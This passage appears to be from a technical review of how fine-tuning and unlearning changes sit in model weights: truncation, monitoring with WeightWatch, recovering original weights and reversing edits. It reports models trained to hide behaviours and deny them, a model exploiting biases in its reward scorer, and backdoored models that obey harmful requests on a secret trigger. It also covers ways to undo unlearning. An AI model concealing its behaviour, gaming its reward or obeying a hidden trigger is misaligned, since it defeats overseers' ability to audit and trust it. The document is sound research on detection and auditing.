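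*Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals* (2023) found that fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large on language-understanding tasks gave deltas with a much lower effective rank than the original weights. *BitDelta* (2024), however, found that a low-rank approximation of the delta between Llama 2 7B and the chat model Vicuna-7B did not fully capture the fine-tuning, even after further training to imitate the full model. The approximation did worst on MT-Bench, a demanding test of multi-turn conversation. Storing each entry of the delta as a single bit worked better, which suggests that for this delta, keeping many directions mattered more than storing each entry precisely.

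Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, truncated deltas from continued pretraining on specialised text. They could drop up to half of the singular values, starting with the smallest, without a significant loss of quality, and found more redundancy in the deltas of larger models. Such a delta could still have many important directions. Half of 4,096 directions is 2,048, and the weaker half may hold little of the energy. In the code-trained model of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, the strongest half held about 90 per cent of the energy.

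Good performance after truncation can also mean that the delta hardly mattered. *LoRA-XS* (2024) took deltas from fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-large models and kept only the top, middle or bottom singular directions. In the self-attention layers, the bottom directions preserved performance about as well as the top ones. The paper suggests that the self-attention deltas were small compared with the original weights and had little influence on the predictions. If the experiment had kept only the top directions of these deltas, readers could have wrongly concluded that those directions carried the whole effect of fine-tuning. The output matrices of the MLP blocks were the most sensitive to truncation.

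*D-QRELO* (2026) found that fine-tuning on more data made the deltas and their singular values larger, which amplified compression errors. Unlearning runs are usually short, so their deltas may be easier to truncate than those of a heavily trained chat model, but this needs to be measured.

The nearest equivalent to a truncation test on an unlearning delta comes from Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *QR-Erase*. Their method works in three steps:

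1. Train adapters on the forget set and on the retain set, which gives one task matrix for each.
2. Remove from the forget matrix the directions it shares with the retain matrix.
3. Subtract what is left from the original weights.

The unlearning delta is thus the negative of a task matrix, and its rank, which the user chooses, is the number of directions it keeps. In Lizzo and Heck's experiments on speech models, forgetting levelled off at rank 8 with the singular value decomposition and at rank 10 with pivoted QR, which takes less computation and builds its directions from selected columns of the matrix. Higher ranks changed accuracy on the forget and retain sets by less than 1 per cent, although they brought the truncated matrix closer to the full one. Lizzo and Heck report similar behaviour on TOFU.

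This is good evidence that forgetting can require far fewer directions than reconstructing the delta accurately, at least on scores taken right after unlearning. It is weaker evidence about full fine-tuning, because the adapter limited the task matrix's rank from the start.

### Restoring whole components

One can also remove the delta from some parts of the model and leave it in others. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B after making each forget ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter, with gradient difference or DPO. Their recovery score is

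1 − L_r / L_u

where L_u is the mean squared difference between the output scores of the unlearned model and the original, and L_r is the same difference after the restoration. If the difference falls from 4 to 1, the recovery score is 0.75.

They first restored the original weights of the last matrix in each MLP block, which many researchers believe stores a model's facts. They did this for five consecutive layers at a time, and the score stayed below 0.001 whichever layers they chose. Removing a large piece of the delta at full rank therefore recovered practically nothing.

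Their other experiments replaced activations instead of weights. They ran the original model, recorded the inputs to those last MLP matrices, and inserted them into the unlearned model. Doing this in only the last two or three layers raised the score to 0.8 or more. Also restoring the attention layers' outputs raised it above 0.9.

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning barely alters the stored facts and mainly changes how the model retrieves them. However, the activation results do not fully identify which weights are responsible. An activation recorded late in the original model depends on all the original layers before it, so inserting it bypasses every change that unlearning made to those layers. The near-zero score for the MLP matrices is also ambiguous, because restoring a damaged matrix may have no effect if its inputs are still badly distorted.

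Some parts of a delta may be unnecessary. Borodin and colleagues reset individual attention heads to their state before continued pretraining. With a well-chosen order, they could reset up to 60 per cent of the heads without a significant drop in quality, and resetting about 15 per cent improved the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics accuracy by up to 4 per cent. They also restored the original singular values of the trained matrices while keeping the trained directions. Quality did not change, so restoring the singular values alone did not undo the adaptation, which was mostly in the directions.

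When Lizzo and Heck made Llama-3-70B forget arithmetic, subtracting the task matrices from all the candidate layers lowered arithmetic accuracy only from 99.5 to 81.3 per cent. Subtracting them only from layers where the task matrix was larger than average lowered it to 20.3 per cent. Accuracy on a separate mathematics benchmark was almost the same in both cases (47.5 per cent with all layers changed and 48.1 per cent with only the selected layers changed). They take this as a sign that the knowledge sits in a few layers. That would explain why the other layers can be left alone, but not why changing them as well brings most of the arithmetic back. Whatever the cause, removing part of an unlearning delta can evidently make the forgetting stronger, so accuracy on the forgotten task may fall before it rises as more of the delta is removed.

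### Monitoring the strongest directions

Zhong and Ragunathan use the strongest directions of a delta to detect when a model is dealing with a topic it has supposedly forgotten. Their method, WeightWatch, needs the original weights but no examples of the forgotten material. In each layer, it decomposes the deltas of the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix, and takes the top 20 output directions of each. It records the range of cosine similarities between the activations and each direction while the model processes ordinary conversations. It then flags any new text in which a token's similarity to a direction falls outside the range for that direction.

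They tested this on three released models. The first is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on altered facts about Harry Potter, and the second is Li and colleagues' RMU model. The third is a "circuit breaker" model, whose training disrupts its internal activations on harmful content. They took the ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a set of chatbot dialogues, after filtering out the forgotten topics.

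| Model | Completions on forgotten topics flagged (%) | False positives, ordinary conversations (%) | False positives, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 91.00 | 1.79 | 0.72 |
| RMU | 36.21 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Circuit breaker | 95.42 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Even these low false positive rates matter a good deal when the forgotten topic is rare. If one conversation in a hundred concerned it, only about a third of the flags would be correct with either the Harry Potter model or the RMU model.

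The measured false-alarm rates are lower than the theoretical upper bound. If a range comes from n − 1 ordinary samples, a new ordinary sample falls outside it with probability 2/n, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. WeightWatch leaves out the last three layers, which gives 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model. With 27,000 conversations, the bound is close to 9 per cent for each type of token (the method keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's). The measured rates are probably lower because the same texts often fall outside the ranges for many directions at once, and because the method allows a small margin around each range.

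A high detection rate shows that some of the top 20 directions respond to the forgotten topic, but not that they cause the forgetting or that 20 directions are enough to reproduce it. A test of rank would vary the number of directions and measure the model's answers.

Rank is also a poor explanation for the gap between 91 and 36 per cent. RMU's first gradients should be close to rank 1, which should make the change easy to detect by monitoring the strongest directions. The number of changed layers may matter more. RMU updates only a few layers, and in the others the delta is zero, so there are no meaningful directions to monitor. Training on internal activations does not by itself make a change hard to detect, since the circuit breaker model was also trained that way and had the highest detection rate.

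Intervening along such directions restored part of the RMU model's performance on the forgotten subjects, while the Harry Potter model resisted.

This intervention edits activations at run time and leaves the weights unchanged, which is different from subtracting part of the delta. Suppose the original matrix and the earlier layers contribute 3 to an activation along some output direction, and the delta adds 5. Removing that direction from the delta takes away the 5 and leaves the 3. Intervening on the activation affects the whole 8, including what the original model would have computed. The result therefore cannot be used as a point on the removal curve for either model.

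The models' different training objectives could explain the contrast at least as well as a difference in rank, with RMU's change confined to a few directions and the Harry Potter change spread over many. RMU scrambles activations, and removing some of the disturbance may let the later layers work normally again. The Harry Potter model learned substitute facts by ordinary fine-tuning. When Zhong and Raghunathan intervened on it, the model named Harry Potter again but credited the books to R. L. Stine. They suspect that this kind of training edits the model's knowledge more deeply. The two models also differ in their original weights, their topics and the number of layers changed, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of rank.

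### Rank-one deltas in model auditing

In an experiment published on an online forum, auditors truncated deltas to rank 1, though for auditing rather than unlearning. They used AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering a particular group of users. Its developers first trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours and then trained it not to admit to it, using LoRA adapters in both stages. The auditors cut every matrix of the combined delta to its strongest direction and asked the resulting model 15 general questions. They gave the answers to a second language model, which made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if one of the guesses was right.

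The success rate was 85 to 98 per cent for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18 to 38 per cent for those that had learned it from example conversations. The auditors suggest that the strongest direction encodes the behaviour and the weaker ones encode the training to conceal it, so truncation removes the concealment. The deltas mostly had stable ranks between 1 and 2, so the strongest direction held at least half of the energy in most matrices. The stable ranks tended to be higher in the models trained on conversations, and the behaviour and its concealment may not have separated as cleanly there.

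The gap probably also reflects how often the models confessed their behaviour before they were trained to conceal it. Those trained on documents confessed 59 per cent of the time, compared with 10.5 per cent for those trained on conversations. At best, truncation returns a model to that earlier state, so it is unlikely to draw a confession from a model that could never describe its own behaviour. The auditors acknowledge that they have not verified their explanation in terms of singular directions. They also did not report a comparison with a delta shrunk evenly to the same size, which might have weakened the concealment as well.

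The auditors tried the method on a model trained to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. At rank 1, which uses a single direction, they identified none, and at ranks 2 and 3 they identified three. This was a brief test on one model, but the result fits the removal curve for 40 separate facts better than the curve for a single block.

The AuditBench deltas combine two stages of training, because the auditors subtracted the model as it was before either stage. A delta for TOFU's invented facts can also combine two stages. Subtracting the model as it was just before unlearning isolates the forgetting, but subtracting the model as it was before it was trained on the facts gives a delta that contains both the learning and the forgetting. The strongest direction in that delta could belong to either. Removing the whole delta would not bring the forgotten facts back, because the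 earlier model had not been trained on them.

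## Finding the change without the original model

All the removal tests so far need the original weights. If a developer unlearns a model before its first release and publishes only the unlearned version, an outsider has to work out from the unlearned weights W_u alone which part of them came from unlearning. This problem doesn't arise for Li and colleagues' RMU model, because its original is public.

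### One matrix, many possible changes

Suppose the developer unlearns with an adapter of rank r and merges it, so that W_u = W₀ + BA, with the scale α/r absorbed into B. For any matrix M of rank r,

W_u = (W_u − M) + M

so W_u − M is a possible original and M is a possible change. For example, let W_u have the rows (5, 0) and (0, 3). The original might have had the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), with a change that added 3 to the first entry. It might equally have had the rows (5, 0) and (0, 1), with a change that added 2 to the last entry. Both changes have rank 1, and W_u contains nothing that favours either.

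An enormous number of candidates for W₀ fit W_u exactly. For a d × d matrix, B and A together have 2dr entries, but r² of these are redundant, because multiplying B by an invertible r × r matrix and A by its inverse leaves BA the same. A rank-r matrix therefore has r(2d − r) free numbers, which is 130,816 for d = 4096 and r = 16, and each choice of those numbers gives a different candidate.

Narrowing down the candidates requires some knowledge of W₀. For example, if W₀ were known to be diagonal, any off-diagonal entry would have to come from the change, but pretrained matrices have no such structure. One could instead run the model with different candidates and keep those that produce good answers, but adjusting 130,816 numbers per matrix to improve the answers is fine-tuning, and so amounts to a relearning attack.

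### Several models with the same original

The problem changes if a developer releases several models that all come from the same W₀, each with its own merged adapter. With n such models, an outsider observes n·d² numbers for each matrix. The unknowns are the shared original and the n changes, or

d² + n·r(2d − r)

numbers in total. With one model, the unknowns always outnumber the observations. With two models, d = 4096 and r = 16, there are about 33.6 million observations and only 17.0 million unknowns.

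Having enough observations is necessary for finding W₀, but it is not sufficient. Subtracting one model from the other cancels W₀ and leaves the difference between the two changes, M₁ − M₂. Suppose both changes have rank 1 and the difference is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Here are two of the many ways to split it:

| | M₁ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First split | rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) | rows (0, 0) and (0, −1) |
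| Second split | rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | rows (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) |

Each split implies a different original. In general, when the difference has rank 2r, the possible splits form a family with 2r² free parameters. For r = 16 that is 512, far fewer than the 130,816 for a single model, but the original is still not uniquely determined. The simple count misses this because it treats all 16.8 million entries of the difference between the two models as independent, when its low rank means that about 261,000 numbers determine them all.

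Each further model narrows the possibilities, provided its change is independent of the others. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that a handful of models can be enough in practice. They closely recovered the shared original weights from several merged LoRA fine-tunes, without training data and without running the models. They used five fine-tunes each for a vision transformer, which classifies pictures, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Averaging the five vision transformers brought the weights only slightly closer to the original. Even if the five changes were independent and equal in size, averaging them would leave an error about 45 per cent as large as each change.

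They also applied the method to versions of the language model Mistral-7B that had been preference-trained with LoRA, and largely restored the text the model had produced before that training. None of the models had undergone unlearning, but the argument depends only on the changes having low rank and the models sharing an original, so it would apply to unlearning adapters too.

### Why a single unlearned release is safer

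A single unlearned release does not meet these conditions, because there is nothing to compare it with. Publishing fine-tunes of the unlearned model would not expose the original either. All of them would contain the same unlearning change, so recovering their shared weights would give W_u, in which the knowledge is still suppressed.

The model a developer starts from for each deletion request therefore matters. If the developer trains a new adapter on W₀ for each request and publishes every merged model, the releases share W₀ and have different low-rank changes, much like the models that Horwitz and colleagues studied. If the developer instead adds each new adapter to the previous release, subtracting one release from the next gives only the latest change, and the first unlearning change stays mixed with W₀ in every release.

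Full fine-tuning removes the rank limit that the argument depends on. If each change can be any d × d matrix, n models give n·d² observations and (n + 1)·d² unknowns, so no number of models is enough. An outsider might keep only the strong directions of each delta and treat the weak ones as noise, but in Altaf's fine-tuning runs the 90% rank was about half the maximum. A change of rank 2,048 in a 4096 × 4096 matrix has 12.6 million free numbers, three-quarters as many as the matrix has entries. By this count, the outsider would need at least four models, and the discarded tenth of the energy would still limit the accuracy of any result.

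### Intruder dimensions as a trace of LoRA

With one model, an outsider could still hope that the change has left a recognisable mark. Intruder dimensions are the best-studied candidate. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found them by comparing the singular directions of a matrix before and after fine-tuning:

1. Decompose the original matrix and the fine-tuned one.
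2. Take the strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix, usually the top ten.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each of these and every output direction of the original.
4. Count a direction as an intruder if its highest similarity is below a threshold, such as 0.5.

A direction can have little similarity to any one of the original directions even though together they span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector equally similar to all of them has a similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each.

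The test's first step requires the original matrix, so someone who has only W_u can't use it. They would have to guess which strong directions are new, and pretrained matrices already have unusually strong directions. Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *The Intruder Threshold* that, before any fine-tuning, the largest singular value in the attention output matrices of OLMo-2-7B was 3.7 times as large as those at the top of the main group.

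Intruder dimensions are also common only at low rank. In Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned on mathematics or code, Shuttleworth and colleagues found them at ranks up to 256. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none, and full fine-tuning almost never put any among the top ten directions. Other training settings matter too. On the smaller model RoBERTa, keeping the scale α at 8 instead of raising it with the rank produced intruders at every rank tested and made the changes more concentrated. A rank-768 adapter had an effective rank above 100 when α was twice the rank but below 50 when α was 8, compared with more than 400 for full fine-tuning. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, while training only B, with A frozen, produced far fewer.

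### How strong a change must be to show up

Xie and Alanwar offer a formula for when an intruder appears. It assumes that the directions of the change are unrelated to those of the original matrix. For a square matrix with singular values σ_i, let

φ(z) = average over i of z / (z² − σ_i²)

and let z₀ be a number slightly above the largest singular value. The change should produce a separate singular direction once its own largest singular value exceeds 1/φ(z₀).

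For a large square matrix of random noise, this threshold is half the largest singular value. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix whose entries have a typical size of 0.02, the largest singular value is about 2.56 and the threshold about 1.28. The rank-1 change from the quantization example has a singular value of 0.41, so it would not show up, and the version with random signs would be a hundred times below the threshold. Spreading a change over many directions therefore makes it harder to detect, even when its total size stays the same.

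Across 18 adapters on seven models, the formula predicted the strength at which an intruder appeared to within a factor of two in 82 per cent of cases. This was no better than using each adapter's median measured threshold for all its layers, which achieved 83 per cent but requires taking the measurements first. The formula was more useful for telling apart layers with and without intruders at the adapter's normal strength. Given one layer of each kind, it ranked them correctly 89 per cent of the time on average.

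Adapters are much easier to detect in some models than in others. At rank 256 and normal strength, 91 per cent of the adapted layers in Mistral-7B had intruders, compared with 8 to 17 per cent in the Qwen and Llama models and none in OLMo-2. Full fine-tuning stayed far below the threshold in every layer. A search for intruders would therefore miss most full fine-tuning and some adapters, so finding none is weak evidence that a model is unchanged.

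Even a visible intruder differs from the change itself, because the change mixes with the original matrix. In the random example, a change with twice the threshold strength produces a singular direction 25 per cent stronger than the change, and its output direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.87 with the true one. Subtracting this singular direction would leave an error 83 per cent as large as the change. At ten times the threshold, the error falls to about 14 per cent. Even an outsider who correctly guessed which direction to remove could therefore accurately undo only a very strong change this way.

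### What scaling down intruders does

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruders cause a fine-tuned model to lose general ability. In each matrix with an intruder, they multiplied the strongest intruder's singular value by a factor λ, so λ = 1 leaves the matrix unchanged and λ = 0 removes that intruder. In the table, "forgetting" is the extra prediction error that fine-tuning caused on text like the model's pretraining data. Both columns show percentage changes from the fine-tuned model.

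| Model and task | LoRA rank | λ | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.7 | −2.7 | −28.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 1 | 0.1 | −8.6 | −35.5 |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −33.2 |

Mild scaling removed up to a third of the forgetting with little or no loss of performance on the new task, but stronger scaling at low rank began to reduce that performance too. On RoBERTa, scaling down a neighbouring original direction instead made forgetting worse, so the benefit did not come simply from shrinking the weights. Xie and Alanwar also compared changes of equal size and found that those in layers above the threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as those in layers below it.

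The number of intruders doesn't measure how much of the change they contain. *VeFA* (2025) found that a layer in RoBERTa could have a moderate number of intruders that held a large share of the update's energy, or the reverse.

No one appears to have published a test of intruder dimensions on unlearned models, and the existing results suggest two opposite outcomes. All the forgetting in these experiments was accidental, whereas in unlearning it is the task. Scaling down the intruders left most of the mathematics in place, so in an unlearned model it might also keep the intended forgetting while repairing the damage to general ability. But the forgotten knowledge also came from pretraining, so it might return along with the general ability.

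The number of intruders in an unlearning adapter is also hard to predict. Small datasets produced fewer of them in rank-8 adapters, which suggests that short unlearning runs would leave few. Gradient ascent could produce more, because the runaway growth that Garg and colleagues measured would push a change well above the threshold. A test on unlearned models would need to score the forget set and general ability separately at each value of λ and include an ordinary LoRA fine-tune for comparison.

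### Reversing single-fact edits

Researchers have had more success without the original matrix when the change alters just one fact. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* as a defence against people who plant false information in models. They focused mainly on the editing method ROME, which replaces a fact by adding a rank-1 matrix to one MLP matrix. For instance, an edit might make a model place the Greek army's headquarters in Glasgow. The defender has the edited model but neither the original matrix nor a prompt that reveals the edit.

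To trace an edit, researchers trained one layer of the model to output the planted answer, such as "Glasgow", when given a fixed, meaningless input and the edited matrix. After training on 600 known edits, the method identified the planted answer in 91 to 99 per cent of new ROME edits, depending on the model. It identified 87 to almost 100 per cent for types of fact absent from the training set. But the researchers made the training edits from the unedited model, so a defender who never had access to that model would need another source of examples.

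Reversing an edit requires no training, only removing the top k singular directions of the edited matrix. The researchers expected the edit to appear among the strongest directions because it has to make one answer overwhelmingly likely. In GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, the strongest direction was almost identical to the edit, with a similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several strong directions.

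The table gives the highest share of edits for which the model returned to its original answer, judged by the next token. The editing methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit change several matrices at once.

| Edit | Model | Directions removed per matrix | Original answer restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, one fact | GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5 |
| ROME, one fact | GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 |
| ROME, one fact | Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0 |
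| ROME, one fact | Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9 |
| MEMIT, one fact | Mistral-7B | 54 | 74.8 |
| MEMIT, one fact | Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 54.9 |
| MEMIT, 1,000 facts | Mistral-7B | 490 | 67 |
| MEMIT, 1,000 facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,065 | 47 |
| AlphaEdit, one fact | GPT2-XL | 475 | 81 |
| AlphaEdit, one fact | Llama 3 8B | 2,162 | 64 |

The headline figure of 94 per cent is the best result on the easiest model. It also depends on choosing the best k by comparing answers with those of the original model, which the defender does not have. The choice of k hardly matters for GPT2-XL, where removing one direction restored 87 per cent. For Llama 3 it restored only 5 per cent, so a poor guess at k would leave most edits in place.

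Removing the false answer was easier than restoring the true one. With 13 directions removed, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the planted answer in 26 per cent of cases, returned to the original in 63 per cent, and gave some third answer in the other 11 per cent. Removing 15 directions from Llama 3's edited matrix left its performance on six language tasks about the same.

AlphaEdit shows that low rank alone does not make a change easy to find. For a single fact, its formula also produces a change of rank at most 1 in each matrix, yet Youssef and colleagues had to remove hundreds or thousands of directions to reverse it. Their tracing accuracy was below 3 per cent. They attribute the difficulty of reversal to AlphaEdit's projection, which keeps the edit away from the inputs that matter for other knowledge and so makes it less prominent. Ju and colleagues' unlearning adapter uses a similar projection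 to protect the retain set, which may also make its change harder to find in the merged weights.

### Why unlearning is harder to trace than an edit

A ROME edit is nearly ideal for a defender because it changes one matrix along one direction, strongly enough to override what the model knew. Unlearning often changes many matrices, and each change may combine the effects of thousands of tokens. The results for MEMIT suggest that such combined changes are harder to undo, because reversal became less accurate and required far more directions when 1,000 edits shared the same matrices.

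Removing strong directions also becomes riskier as the number of matrices grows. The harmless result on Llama 3 came from changing a single matrix. Llama-2-7B has 224 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, so taking the top 15 directions out of each would remove 3,360 directions, most of them probably important parts of the original model.

An edit plants a specific answer in the weights, and the tracing method is trained to recover that answer. Most unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, suppress the old answers without planting new ones, so there is no new answer to recover. Unlearning that trains the model on substitute facts is more like editing, and tracing might work better there.

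The change may also lie outside the strongest directions of W_u. RepSelect puts its change in weaker gradient directions, and a delta from full fine-tuning may be too diffuse to appear among the strong directions of W_u. RMU with an adapter is probably the most promising target, because its change should be concentrated in a few layers and directions. But no one seems to have tried these reversal methods on an unlearned model.

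### Detecting a change without locating it

Zhong and Raghunathan tested whether WeightWatch, their monitoring method, works without the original model. They took the strongest directions from the fine-tuned weights instead of from the delta. They used five models with backdoors planted during preference training. These models comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger.

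| Model | Triggered completions flagged (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan 1 | 7.35 | 9.72 |
| Trojan 2 | 100.00 | 9.74 |
| Trojan 3 | 45.05 | 9.80 |
| Trojan 4 | 43.13 | 10.08 |
| Trojan 5 | 100.00 | 9.68 |

With the original weights, the method had detected practically every triggered completion on all five models, with about 1 per cent false positives. Without them, detection was perfect on two models but no better than chance on the first, where the method flagged triggered text slightly less often than ordinary text. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise left over from the models' random initialisation obscures the signal. All five models had the same kind of training, so an outsider who knows how a model was changed still cannot predict whether the change will be detectable. The test did not include unlearned models.

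Detecting that a model has undergone unlearning can be much easier than finding the weight change responsible. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) trained simple classifiers to distinguish unlearned models from originals by their text outputs, and classifiers that used internal activations were almost perfect. According to the paper, such traces could help someone reverse-engineer what a model has forgotten. An attacker who knew the forgotten topic could choose training data for a relearning attack, but would still have just as many possible matrices to subtract from W_u.
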